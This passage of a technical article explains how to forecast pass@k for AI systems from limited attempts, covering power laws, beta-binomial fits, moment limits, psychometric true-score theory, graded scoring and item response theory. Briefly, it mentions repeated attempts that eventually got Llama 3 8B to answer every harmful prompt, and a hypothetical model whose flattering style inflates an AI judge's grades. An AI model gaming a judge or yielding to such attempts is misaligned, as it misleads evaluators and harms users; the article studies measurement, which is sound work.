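This happens because different tasks dominate the average at different values of k. After 100 attempts, the chance that a task is still unsolved is about 0.003% if its success rate is 10%, but 37% if the rate is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%. After k attempts, only tasks with success rates of around 1/k or less still contribute much to the average. In the Beta(0.5, 1.5) example, about 13% of tasks have success rates below 1%, and they account for more than four fifths of the failures that remain after 100 attempts.

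*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) has a short derivation of the power law. Suppose the density of success rates near zero is about c·p^(α−1). For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so the expected share of unsolved tasks is

∫ e^(−pk) c p^(α−1) dp.

Replacing pk with z takes k out of the integral and leaves

c k^(−α) ∫ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz = c Γ(α) k^(−α),

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is a constant that does not depend on k. The exponent therefore depends only on the shape of the distribution near zero. For Beta(0.5, 1.5), the formula gives 1.13/√k, or 11.3% unsolved after 100 attempts, compared with an exact value of 11.2%. Cutting the failures by a factor of ten would take a hundred times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

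The unsolved share follows a power law only if some tasks are very hard. If every task has a success rate of at least 5%, the unsolved share after k attempts is at most 0.95^k. Schaeffer and colleagues found a case without very hard tasks in data on attempts to make models answer harmful requests. The attempts on Llama 3 8B eventually worked on every prompt, and failures fell faster than any power law.

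Impossible tasks put a ceiling on pass@k. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted beta distributions to pass@k curves for mathematics and coding, with an extra factor for this ceiling. The failures that remain below the ceiling fall roughly as a power of the number of attempts. The exponent was typically about 0.35, so cutting these failures tenfold takes about 700 times as many attempts. Levi also matched the curves with a different model, in which all tasks have the same success rate but successive attempts become less independent. A pass@k curve alone therefore does not show why success improves slowly.

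Because pass@k depends on different tasks at different k, an improvement at k = 1 can disappear at larger k. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. The training raised its average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business settings. With five attempts per task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

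### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

Kazdan and colleagues wanted to forecast pass@k for k far larger than the number of attempts an evaluator can practically run per task. The most common approach was to estimate pass@k for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. They point out that this breaks the assumptions of ordinary line-fitting. The estimates for different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent, and some estimates are much more precise than others.

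Even precise estimates can mislead if k is too small for the power law to hold yet. Kazdan and colleagues describe a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws, one of which dominates at small k and the other at large k. For example, if the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.76/k + 0.04/k^0.2, a single power law fitted to its values at one and five attempts predicts that 0.14% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 1.1%, about eight times as high.

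The version of line-fitting that Kazdan and colleagues tested also treats the logarithm of pass@k as a straight line, so its forecast keeps rising and eventually exceeds 100%. With the 200 programming tasks, a line fitted to pass@1 through pass@4 reaches 100% after about 14 attempts. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues studied applies to the negative logarithm of pass@k, so its forecast can never exceed 100%. Fitted to the same four values, it gives 88% for pass@100, close to the beta-binomial forecast. Some of the poor performance of line-fitting in the tests by Kazdan and colleagues may therefore come from the choice of line.

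An earlier method, used by Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the tasks into bins by raw pass rate and chooses a distribution whose probability in each bin matches the share of tasks there. Raw pass rates include chance variation, but this method treats them as true success rates, a mistake that folding avoids. Kazdan and colleagues compared the binned fit with the beta-binomial fit on 10,000 simulated tasks, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 100 attempts at each task. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, which they attribute to the widths of the bins, while the beta-binomial fit closely matched the true distribution. The earlier method was meant to estimate the exponent of the power law, not to forecast pass@k. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, its relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from line-fitting.

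The two teams, which share several members, also disagree about whether the distribution needs an adjustable upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a good fit required one, because the success rates of weak models often go no higher than 0.1 or even 0.01. Kazdan and colleagues found that adding one did not improve forecasts.

### Spending more attempts on harder tasks

Since the hardest tasks matter most at large k, Kazdan and colleagues also changed how attempts are divided among tasks. Their rule picks a task with the fewest passes so far and, among those, one with the fewest attempts. The evaluator therefore sets a task aside once the system passes it, and returns to it only when every other task has a pass. The beta-binomial likelihood still applies because it allows the number of attempts to differ between tasks.

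They support this rule with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If evaluators knew each task's success rate p, they should make the number of attempts at it proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). Tasks with p = 1/(2k), or 0.5% for pass@100, would then get the most attempts. This formula gives impossible tasks no attempts, whereas the rule gives them most of the attempts, because evaluators don't know in advance which tasks are impossible and can only tell them from hard ones by repeated failures. In a simulation where half the tasks were impossible and the rest had a success rate of 30%, dividing the attempts equally made the forecasts too high. The new rule brought them close to the correct 50% much sooner.

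Another simulation had 64 tasks, again with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 attempts in total. When each task got four attempts, the forecast of pass@1000 was typically off by 0.4 percentage points with the beta-binomial method and by about 17 with the binned method. With the new rule, the errors fell to 0.2 and about 5 points, respectively. This test favours the beta-binomial method because an even spread is itself a beta distribution, with α = β = 1.

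The main test used real results from earlier studies, which had recorded 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks from MATH (competition mathematics), CodeContests (competitive programming) and AdvBench (harmful requests), with three to six models on each dataset. Kazdan and colleagues gave each method at most 10,000 attempts in total, usually fewer than 100 per task, and compared its forecasts with the full record. Their own method's forecasts came closest across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. Line-fitting did especially badly and often predicted success rates above 100%, which they capped at 100% before scoring. The binned method did better, but its forecasts were consistently too low at large k.

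This comparison combined the new fit with the new way of dividing attempts, so it does not show how much each contributed. Kazdan and colleagues say the benefit of the new way of dividing attempts is hard to isolate on these datasets.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) later used the beta-binomial approach to adjust forecasts of success on MATH when answers have a length limit. The adjustment brought the forecasts closer to the measured pass@k, but the paper tested it only up to ten attempts per question, where the shape of the distribution near zero matters much less than it does with many attempts.

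### When forecasts go wrong

Squared error in pass@k can make a forecast look better than it is. If a system eventually solves 99.8% of tasks, a forecast of 99.999% is off by only 0.2 percentage points, but it understates the failures by a factor of about 200. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, found an error of this size in four case studies that used part of the same collection of 10,000-attempt records. They fitted a beta-binomial distribution to the counts that 64 attempts per task would produce on average, then compared its forecast for 1,000 attempts with an estimate from the full data.

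| Tasks and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, from full data | Beta-binomial forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 68% | 72% |

The large error is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had a success rate above 20% on 126 of the 127 problems, but passed the remaining one only 13 times in 10,000 attempts. That problem alone causes nearly all the failures after 1,000 attempts. A smooth beta distribution that fits the 126 easier problems gives almost no probability to a success rate that low. The rule for concentrating on hard tasks might have helped, since Kazdan and colleagues found it most useful when a benchmark has a few very hard tasks among many easier ones.

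On CodeContests, the result depends on how one treats the 87 tasks, out of 140, that the model never solved in 10,000 attempts. The 68% figure allows for a small chance of success on each of them. If their success rates are exactly zero, 71% of tasks remain unsolved, and the forecast is almost right.

### Two good fits with different forecasts

The 200 programming tasks raise the same question. Suppose that 20% of the tasks are impossible for the system and the success rates of the rest follow Beta(0.83, 1.83). This model predicts 99.7, 41.0, 29.4, 19.6 and 10.3 tasks with zero to four passes, compared with the recorded 98, 44, 28, 19 and 11. Its goodness-of-fit statistic is 0.4. The plain beta distribution scores 0.01, but chance alone often produces values larger than either, so the counts give no real reason to prefer one model. Their forecasts nonetheless move far apart as k grows:

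| Attempts (k) | Raw pass rates | Beta(0.5, 1.5) | 20% impossible, Beta(0.83, 1.83) for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 43% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 66% | 64% |
| 100 | 51% | 89% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 96% | 80% |

An ordinary error bar accounts for chance in the counts but not for a wrong choice of distribution family. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, the 95% confidence interval for pass@100 runs from about 80% to 95%, which excludes the other model's forecast of 77%.

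A good fit to four attempts per task is therefore evidence only about performance over roughly four attempts. The two models agree closely over that range because both describe how many tasks the system passes sometimes or often. They differ on how many of the 98 unsolved tasks have a success rate of 1% and how many have a rate of zero, but four failures are nearly as likely at either rate. Adding more tasks might eventually separate these two models, but Singh and Singh prove that other distributions would still give identical counts for four attempts and different forecasts. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version of their method that includes a group of impossible tasks, but an evaluator using it still has to estimate the group's size from the same failures.

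Singh and Singh recommend measuring pass@k directly, with at least k attempts per task, wherever that is practical. For larger k, they recommend reporting the range of pass@k values compatible with the counts. They also recommend stating that any single forecast depends on the assumed distribution, and reporting how well it predicted results held back from the fit.

In the programming example, the most informative next step would be to retry the 98 unsolved tasks. The plain beta distribution predicts that the system would solve about 40 of them with ten more attempts at each, and the model with impossible tasks predicts about 33, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the predictions are about 76 and 53, far enough apart to decide between the two models. That would take 9,800 attempts, about twelve times as many as the original test. If any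 tasks remained unsolved after that, pass@k would still be uncertain at much larger values of k.

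## How much pass/fail scoring hides

The two models in the last section fitted the same counts but gave different forecasts, because four attempts per task leave part of the capability distribution undetermined. If a system attempts every task t times, the numbers of passes determine only the first t *moments* of the distribution of success rates. Adding tasks makes the estimates of those moments more precise but doesn't determine any further moments.

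The r-th moment, written mᵣ, is the average of pʳ over the task population. The first moment is the mean success rate, and the first two give the variance of success rates across tasks, m₂ − m₁². Higher moments depend on finer features of the distribution's shape.

### Why the counts stop at t moments

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes and the system attempts each task twice. It passes a task with success rate p twice with probability p², once with probability 2p(1 − p) and never with probability (1 − p)². Averaging over tasks gives

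P(2) = m₂, P(1) = 2m₁ − 2m₂, P(0) = 1 − 2m₁ + m₂.

Two distributions with the same m₁ and m₂ therefore predict the same counts, however much they differ otherwise. More generally, for any t, the binomial probability C(t, s) pˢ(1 − p)^(t−s) is a polynomial of degree t in p, so its average over tasks depends only on m₁ to mₜ. Random grading errors don't change this, because they only replace p with b + (a − b)p.

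The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the moments from the pass counts. If a task has s passes in t attempts, C(s, r)/C(t, r) is the share of all groups of r attempts in which every attempt passed. The average of this share over tasks estimates mᵣ. For the 200 programming tasks from the last section, the estimates of the first four moments are 0.251, 0.126, 0.079 and 0.055. A fifth moment would need groups of five attempts, but each task was attempted only four times.

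The limit on pass@k has the same cause. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Andrey Kolmogorov's theorem that n attempts at a task allow an unbiased estimate of a function of p only if the function is a polynomial of degree n or less. The chance of at least one pass in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is a polynomial of degree k, so an unbiased estimate of it needs at least k attempts.

In extreme cases, a few moments determine the whole distribution. System A from the first section, which solves half the tasks every time and the rest never, would never pass a task exactly once in two attempts, which is possible only if every success rate is 0 or 1. System B, which solves every task half the time, would pass a quarter of the tasks twice. Its m₂ would then equal m₁², so its success rates have no variance. But Singh and Singh prove that t attempts normally leave a range of possible values for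 pass@k at every k above t.

### Identical data from different distributions

Suppose one system's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while another system has a success rate of 0.211 on half the tasks and 0.789 on the other half. The first three moments of both distributions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The fourth moment is 0.200 for the even spread and 0.194 for the two groups.

| Passes | Even spread | Two groups |
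| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 out of 3 | 25% each | 25% each |
| 0 out of 4 | 20% | 19.4% |
| 1 out of 4 | 20% | 22.2% |
| 2 out of 4 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 3 out of 4 | 20% | 22.2% |
| 4 out of 4 | 20% | 19.4% |

With three attempts per task, even a million tasks could not separate these systems. With four, an evaluator using a standard test of fit at the 5% level would need about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of rejecting the even spread when the two groups are the truth. A fifth attempt would cut that to about 400 tasks and reduce the total number of attempts from about 4,400 to 2,000.

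Despite the small differences in the table, the forecasts differ enormously. After 100 attempts per task, the expected share of unsolved tasks is 1/101, or about 1%, for the even spread. For the two groups, it is about 2 in 100 billion, because even the harder tasks are very unlikely to remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Singh and Singh use the same construction, with more groups, to match an even spread for 64 attempts per task.

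They also show how to find the most extreme distributions that reproduce a given set of counts. For four attempts, these have three groups of tasks, one of which is either impossible or solved every time. Applied to the 200 programming tasks, their method gives the following:

| | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rates | 0 on 33% of tasks, 0.24 on 50%, 0.74 on 17% | 0.07 on 64% of tasks, 0.54 on 33%, 1 on 3% |
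| pass@4 | 51% | 51% |
| pass@10 | 64% | 70% |
| pass@100 | 67% | 99.97% |

The two columns give the limits for every distribution that matches the counts exactly, including smooth ones, even though no one would expect real tasks to come in exactly three kinds. The 89% from the beta distribution is one value in a wide range, and that range doesn't yet allow for chance in a sample of 200 tasks. Singh and Singh derive a cautious 95% interval from the number of tasks with no passes, which puts pass@100 anywhere from 44% to almost 100%.

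The width of the range varies greatly across real benchmarks. Singh and Singh calculated it for their four case studies, assuming unlimited tasks of the same mix but only 16 attempts at each. The share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case, but on MATH by a factor of 183 for Llama 3 8B and 2,612 for Llama 3 70B. With 64 attempts per task, the MATH ranges narrowed to about 3%, and the GSM8K range narrowed almost to a single value.

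The GSM8K counts therefore contained the information that the beta-binomial forecast missed. With enough tasks, a more flexible fit could have found the one very hard problem.

### Lord's work on test scores

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, studied tests on which each person answers n questions and the examiner counts the right answers. A person's "true score" is the proportion they would get right in the long run, and the examiner wants to know how true scores are distributed across a large group. Each person corresponds to a task in a benchmark, and each question to one attempt at that task.

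*Estimating True Measurements From Fallible Measurements (Binomial Case)* (Lord, 1962) set out the binomial version of the problem. *A Strong True-Score Theory, With Applications* (Lord, 1964) listed uses for an estimated distribution of true scores, including predicting scores on a longer version of a test, much as AI researchers now forecast results for more attempts.

*Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (An Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)* (Lord, 1967) states the limit. Any distribution with the right first n moments reproduces the observed scores, so no one can determine the true one, "even given an infinite number of observations". As with matrix inversion in physics, Lord's exact solutions for real samples usually swung up and down and included negative frequencies. For one 15-question test taken by 3,135 people, the swings were so large that the observed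 scores would have been almost invisible on the same plot.

Lord dealt with this problem by assuming that the distribution is smooth. Two distributions with the same first n moments also have the same best-fitting polynomial of degree n. If n is above 15 or so, that polynomial should be very close to any ordinary smooth curve, so the two distributions must be close to each other. Lord kept this as the main conclusion of his 1969 journal article.

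The argument is much weaker for four attempts. Adding a gentle wave to the even spread can give a density that is 0.2 at a success rate of 0, stays between about 0.7 and 1.3 over most of the range, and reaches 1.8 at a success rate of 1. This wave, which follows a formula from Singh and Singh, leaves the first four moments unchanged. The new density looks fairly smooth, but the share of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts falls from 0.1% to 0.02%.

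Lord found that even with longer tests, assuming a smooth distribution did not always determine its shape. In one sample of about 20,000 pupils, a plain bell-shaped distribution and one with an extra bump both fitted the scores well, though a second sample favoured the bell. The two shapes predicted similar observed scores, so Lord thought the choice would often make little practical difference. That is reasonable for predictions close to the data, but not for pass@1,000, which depends almost entirely on the success rates nearest zero.

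Lord also warned against trusting a convenient formula. After several years of trying formulas with four adjustable parameters, Lord concluded that they did not describe true scores well enough in general. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) lists the beta distribution, which has only two parameters, among the usual ways to force a unique answer. Another is to assume a small number of groups. If an evaluator assumed two groups of tasks in the earlier example, three attempts per task would be enough to arrive at success rates of 0.211 and 0.789, even if the true rates were spread evenly.

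### How far off an estimate can be

Statisticians have since worked out how large the error can be. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) measured it with the *earth mover's distance*. If each distribution is a pile of earth along a line, this is the average distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other. It also equals the area between the two cumulative curves. Suppose every task has a true success rate of 0.5. An estimate that puts them all at 0.45 is off by 0.05, and one that puts half at 0 and half at 1 is off by 0.5. Some common measures of distance would rate both estimates as equally bad.

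Tian and colleagues proved that with t attempts per task, the worst-case expected error is more than 1/(4t) for any method and any number of tasks. Their proof starts from two distributions that have the same first t moments but are more than 1/(2t) apart. Both produce the same data, so no estimate can do better than one halfway between them. With four attempts, the bound is about 0.06, or success rates that are off by an average of six percentage points. The even spread and the two groups are 0.128 apart, so with three attempts any estimate must be off by at least 0.064 for one of them.

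They also found a method that comes within a constant factor of this bound if there are enough tasks. It estimates the t moments and then searches for a distribution that matches them. The remaining error is at most π/t, because polynomials of degree t can approximate any function that changes gradually, and the moments determine the average of every such polynomial. With four attempts this guarantee is weak, since π/4 is 0.79 and two distributions of success rates can be at most 1 apart.

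Treating raw pass rates as success rates is less accurate, and the error shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the number of attempts per task. System B has a success rate of 0.5 on every task, but with four attempts per task its raw pass rates range from 0 to 1, and the error is 0.19 even with unlimited tasks. With sixteen attempts per task, the error is 0.10.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) studied *nonparametric maximum likelihood*, a method closer to forward-folding. It finds a distribution that, when folded through the binomial formula, makes the recorded counts most probable. Unlike the beta-binomial fit, it doesn't assume that the distribution belongs to a particular family. Vinayak and colleagues proved that the method's error also shrinks as 1/t, as long as t is no larger than about the logarithm of the number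 of tasks, N. For somewhat larger t, where moment matching fails because the high moments become too noisy, the error shrinks as 1/√(t log N). No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

More than one distribution may tie for the best fit. For the 200 programming tasks, the distributions with the lowest and highest forecasts both reproduce the counts exactly, so both are maximum-likelihood solutions. Software that returns a single solution would not show this, so an evaluator should also calculate the range of forecasts.

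The error is also usually smaller than in the worst case. Tian and colleagues tested their method on 25,156 airline flights, each with its own probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late. Using only six or ten records per flight, they recovered a distribution very close to the one from at least 50 records. But an estimate with a small earth mover's distance from the true distribution can still give a poor forecast for many attempts. If 1% of tasks have a success rate of 0.01, estimating their rate as zero changes the distance by only 0.0001 but lowers the forecast for pass@1,000 by about one percentage point.

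### Quality behind the pass mark

A pass mark also hides how good each answer was. Many graders judge quality on a scale but report only whether the answer reached a cutoff. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied what this does when an AI judge's verdicts are used as rewards to train another model. Evaluations scored this way have the same problem.

Suppose the hidden quality scores follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the cutoff is 0. About 31% of answers pass. Suppose a change to the system then multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by 1.5, so the mean becomes −0.75 and the standard deviation 1.5. Passing answers get better and failing answers get worse, but every verdict stays the same. Cole calls this change a *stretch*. Adding more pass/fail criteria does not reveal it, because each criterion can have its own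 stretch.

A third grade can reveal the stretch. If answers between −1 and 0 earn partial credit, 38% of answers fall in that band before the stretch and 26% after it. The share of answers above each cutoff shows how many standard deviations that cutoff lies from the mean, so it takes two cutoffs to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. Cole proves that under normal distributions with fixed cutoffs, three grades remove the ambiguity completely. Without that assumption, grades beyond the third still help, but changes within a single grade stay hidden.

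Cole tested this on answers to MATH and to SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. A fixed AI judge gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. Cole fitted the normal model to these grades and stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which made 14 cases over the two datasets. None of the stretches changed the pass/fail results, which follows from the mathematics. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a test could detect each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the test used the exact distributions, which a real evaluator would have to estimate. The stretches were also artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often training causes them.

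A separate part of the model treats ordinary improvement as one shared factor that raises the scores on all criteria together. On MATH and SciBench, this predicted how grades would change during training much better than assuming no change, although the errors were still larger than chance would explain. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, it did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that improvement on such varied tasks may affect each criterion separately.

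A finer grading scale cannot reveal a shift that looks exactly like ordinary improvement. If a model learns a polished, flattering style that raises the score on every criterion in the same proportions as real skill would, the judge's grades will be the same in both cases. Cole constructed two such models whose implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, although each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades was as common for one as for the other. Searches through the actual training runs found no natural example. Only outside evidence, such as answers that people have checked, can rule out such a shift.

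### What it costs to see more

The easiest remedy is to keep information that the grader already produces. Dropping the middle grade saves no grading effort, and in Cole's data the judge used it for about 17% of ratings. Finer scales have drawbacks. Every cutoff has to stay in the same place, and in Cole's tests the cutoffs appeared to drift by several times more than chance would explain. Using five grades instead of three on seven criteria would also raise the number of possible combinations from 2,187 to 78,125, most of them too rare to measure.

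For numerical answers, an evaluator can give credit according to the size of the error. Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026), in *CME-SpectrumBench*, tested how well AI models read measurements from simulated physics experiments. An answer x scores

γ²/((x − x₀)² + γ²),

where x₀ is the true value and γ is a typical experimental error. An exact answer scores 1, an error of γ scores 0.5 and an error of 3γ scores 0.1. A pass mark at γ would treat errors of 1.1γ and 100γ alike, while this formula gives 0.45 and 0.0001. Averaging then hides much of the gain, as it does with success rates. Saving the errors themselves avoids this and lets others apply a different tolerance later.

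However, partial credit does not measure the success rate. A program that fails the same one of ten tests on every attempt scores 90% each time but never succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against putting test cases into the pass@k formula as if they were attempts. Doing so here would turn nine passed tests into nine successful attempts out of ten and give a pass@2 of 100%.

Answer probabilities could give the success rate from a single run. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, so if the answer is one letter, the probability of the right letter is the success rate. With exact success rates for every task, the moment limit would no longer apply. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this rarely works for longer answers. A task may have many correct solutions, and a model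 can produce the same text from different fragments. If the model reasons before answering, the final probability also depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run. The method therefore takes very little compute but is mostly limited to short, fixed answers from models whose probabilities are available. Some ability models also use these probabilities.

Running more attempts works for any task. The total needed depends on how the evaluator divides them, because not every task needs the same number. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes that if a fixed share of the units (here, tasks) has at least M observations (attempts), the data determine the first M moments of the distribution. The evaluator must choose those tasks at random, not by how hard they look. Giving 100 attempts to a random 20 of the 200 programming tasks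 would take 2,000 attempts, two and a half times the original test. This would measure pass@100 with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

Stopping at the first pass reduces the number of attempts further. Hu and colleagues repeated each task until the model had passed once or twice, up to a limit such as 100,000 attempts, and could measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models. For pass@100, the evaluator only has to record whether the model passed within 100 attempts. Under the two models from the last section, that would take an average of about 21 or 29 attempts per task, so the original 800 attempts would cover roughly 30 to 40 tasks. This is a good use of attempts for estimating pass@100, but not for estimating the average score, which needs many different tasks.

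Hu and colleagues estimate the success rate as the number of passes divided by the number of attempts, which is too high on average if they stop at the first pass. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate would be about 0.7%. Grader errors also add up over so many attempts. With the grader from the earlier example, an impossible task will appear solved after about ten attempts. Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that random guessing would almost never pass, for much the same reason.

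Graded difficulty needs fewer attempts but more preparation. Wong and colleagues made five versions of each of 38 kinds of question, with increasing noise or blur. Without tools, the best model averaged 0.34 over all versions and 0.48 on the clearest ones. Letting models write and run code raised the best scores to 0.46 and 0.68, but helped little when the noise or blur was severe. A single average would have hidden where the improvement stopped. Wong and colleagues' simulator can produce harder versions on demand, but for most benchmarks people would have to write them and check that they are harder. The evaluator also has to assume that results on one version help predict results on the others.

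## Fitting system ability and task difficulty together

Wong and colleagues could make harder versions of a question as needed. Most benchmarks already mix easy and hard tasks, but nobody knows beforehand how hard each one is for AI systems. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for testing people, estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same table of results.

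IRT is analogous to forward-folding, though it has its own history and vocabulary. It predicts the chance that each system passes each task from trial values of ability and difficulty, then adjusts those values to fit the recorded results. IRT estimates each task's response in the same fit as the abilities, whereas physicists calibrate a detector before they use it. This partly makes up for the lack of AI systems of known capability to calibrate the tasks with.

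### The response curve of a task

Several recent studies of AI benchmarks use the *two-parameter logistic model*. The probability that system i passes task j is

Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the system's ability, bⱼ is the task's difficulty and aⱼ is its *discrimination*. A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. If the ability is one unit above the difficulty, the system passes 73% of the time when a = 1 and 95% of the time when a = 3.

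The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over the whole table, with P for each pass and 1 − P for each failure. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, maximise this likelihood by alternating between two easier problems, starting from rough values based on the recorded results. They hold the task curves fixed and find the ability that best fits each system's results, then hold those abilities fixed and refit each task's curve to the systems that passed and failed it. They repeat both steps until the estimates settle, though the result may not be the best fit overall.

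After each round they also rescale the numbers, because the data do not determine the scale's zero or unit. A system with ability 2 passes a task with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5 about 82% of the time. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves that probability unchanged. So does halving every ability and difficulty while doubling every discrimination. In general, the predictions stay the same under

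θ* = (θ − m)/s, b* = (b − m)/s, a* = s·a,

for any m and any positive s. Evaluators therefore choose a convention, such as a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among a reference group of systems. An ability of 3 then means three standard deviations above that group's average, and it would be a different number with a different group.

The logistic shape is a stronger assumption. If each curve could take any rising shape, an evaluator could stretch one part of the ability scale, compress another and adjust the curves to compensate. The data would then determine only the order of the systems, and calling one gap in ability twice as large as another would be meaningless.

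### Precision and the ceiling

With one attempt per task, a system's own results determine only its mean success rate. Other systems' results show which tasks are hard, and the logistic curve turns that into an estimate of how often this system would pass each one. Pass/fail results can therefore give a precise estimate of a system's ability if the tasks vary in difficulty and the curve has the right shape.

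The precision depends on the *Fisher information*, which for one task is

Iⱼ(θ) = aⱼ² Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ).

If the task curves are known, the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A task provides the most information when the system passes it half the time, and almost none when success is nearly certain.

If 100 tasks all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a system that passes 50 of them has an estimated ability of ln(50/50) = 0. The information is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, so the standard error is 0.2. A system that passes 98 has an estimated ability of ln(98/2) = 3.9, but the information is 100 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96, so the standard error is 0.7. One more pass would raise the first estimate by 0.04 and the second by 0.7. If a system passed all 100 tasks, the likelihood would keep rising with ability, so the estimate would not be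 finite.

Harder tasks solve this problem. On 100 tasks of difficulty 4, the stronger system's standard error would fall back to 0.2. If the evaluator doesn't know in advance how strong a system is, using tasks with a range of difficulties is safer. With 100 tasks spaced evenly from −5 to 5, the standard error is about 0.32 at an ability of 0 and 0.37 at 3.9.

An error in the curve's shape also distorts ability estimates most near the ceiling. Suppose crashes make every system fail 1% of attempts, regardless of ability. Then 98 passes on the equal tasks imply an ability of 4.6 instead of 3.9. If the rate is 2%, even a system of unlimited ability would pass only 98 on average, so the estimate has no upper limit. For a system with 50 passes, these crash rates raise the estimate by only 0.02 and 0.04.

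A benchmark can still be useful for comparing other systems after the best ones reach its ceiling. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes the point where the top two or three models score around 95% from the point where most models score above 90%. The benchmark stops separating strong models from weak ones only at the second point.

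### Choosing the next question

A task is most informative when a system passes it about half the time, so an evaluator can save effort by giving different systems different tasks. Educational testers call this *adaptive testing*. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using published results from 102 models. To test a new model, they repeatedly chose the unused question with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate and updated the estimate based on the answer, stopping after a fixed number of questions.

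They tried the method on saved versions of six models from different stages of training. The method gave early versions mostly easy questions and late ones mostly hard questions. To check the results, they used each model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the typical error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing questions. Scores also fluctuated much less from one saved version to the next. Against another earlier method, which used 143 questions, the error was about the same (8.6 places against 8.7), but scores fluctuated less than a third as much.

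Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions mainly to the ability scale, and the smaller fluctuations to the choice of questions. They also found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so the fit helps locate broken tasks.

An adaptive test relies on curves from earlier systems, so it will misplace a new system whose strengths follow a different pattern. This can happen when curves shift between generations of models.

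### Many tasks, few systems

AI benchmarks usually have more questions than models tested, which makes the task curves hard to estimate. A school test, by contrast, may have thousands of test-takers and fifty questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable questions. In that paper, "ability" means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request.

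Within every benchmark, the questions' discriminations varied about tenfold. A simpler model that gives all questions the same discrimination fitted significantly worse on all eight benchmarks. A more complicated model adds a minimum pass rate for lucky guesses, and another also adds a maximum below 100% for slips, which gives the curve the same form as the formula for an imperfect grader. By a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the first of these was better for only one benchmark and the second for none.

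The estimated discriminations can be badly exaggerated when there are few systems. Suppose the weaker half of the systems all fail a question and the stronger half all pass it. A steeper curve always fits those results better, so the estimate grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore regularized the estimates with a prior that pulls extreme values towards ordinary ones.

To test the prior, they randomly split the models in half and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without the prior, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With the prior, they kept 68% and 76%. An evaluator who picks the questions with the highest discrimination from an unregularized fit will therefore pick many that scored high only by chance.

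Answer probabilities, which for short answers can give a success rate from a single run, can also make the curves more precise. Takayama and Shimizu combine them with ordinary passes and failures. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.7, their method counts it as seven tenths of a pass. It chooses the parameters that minimise

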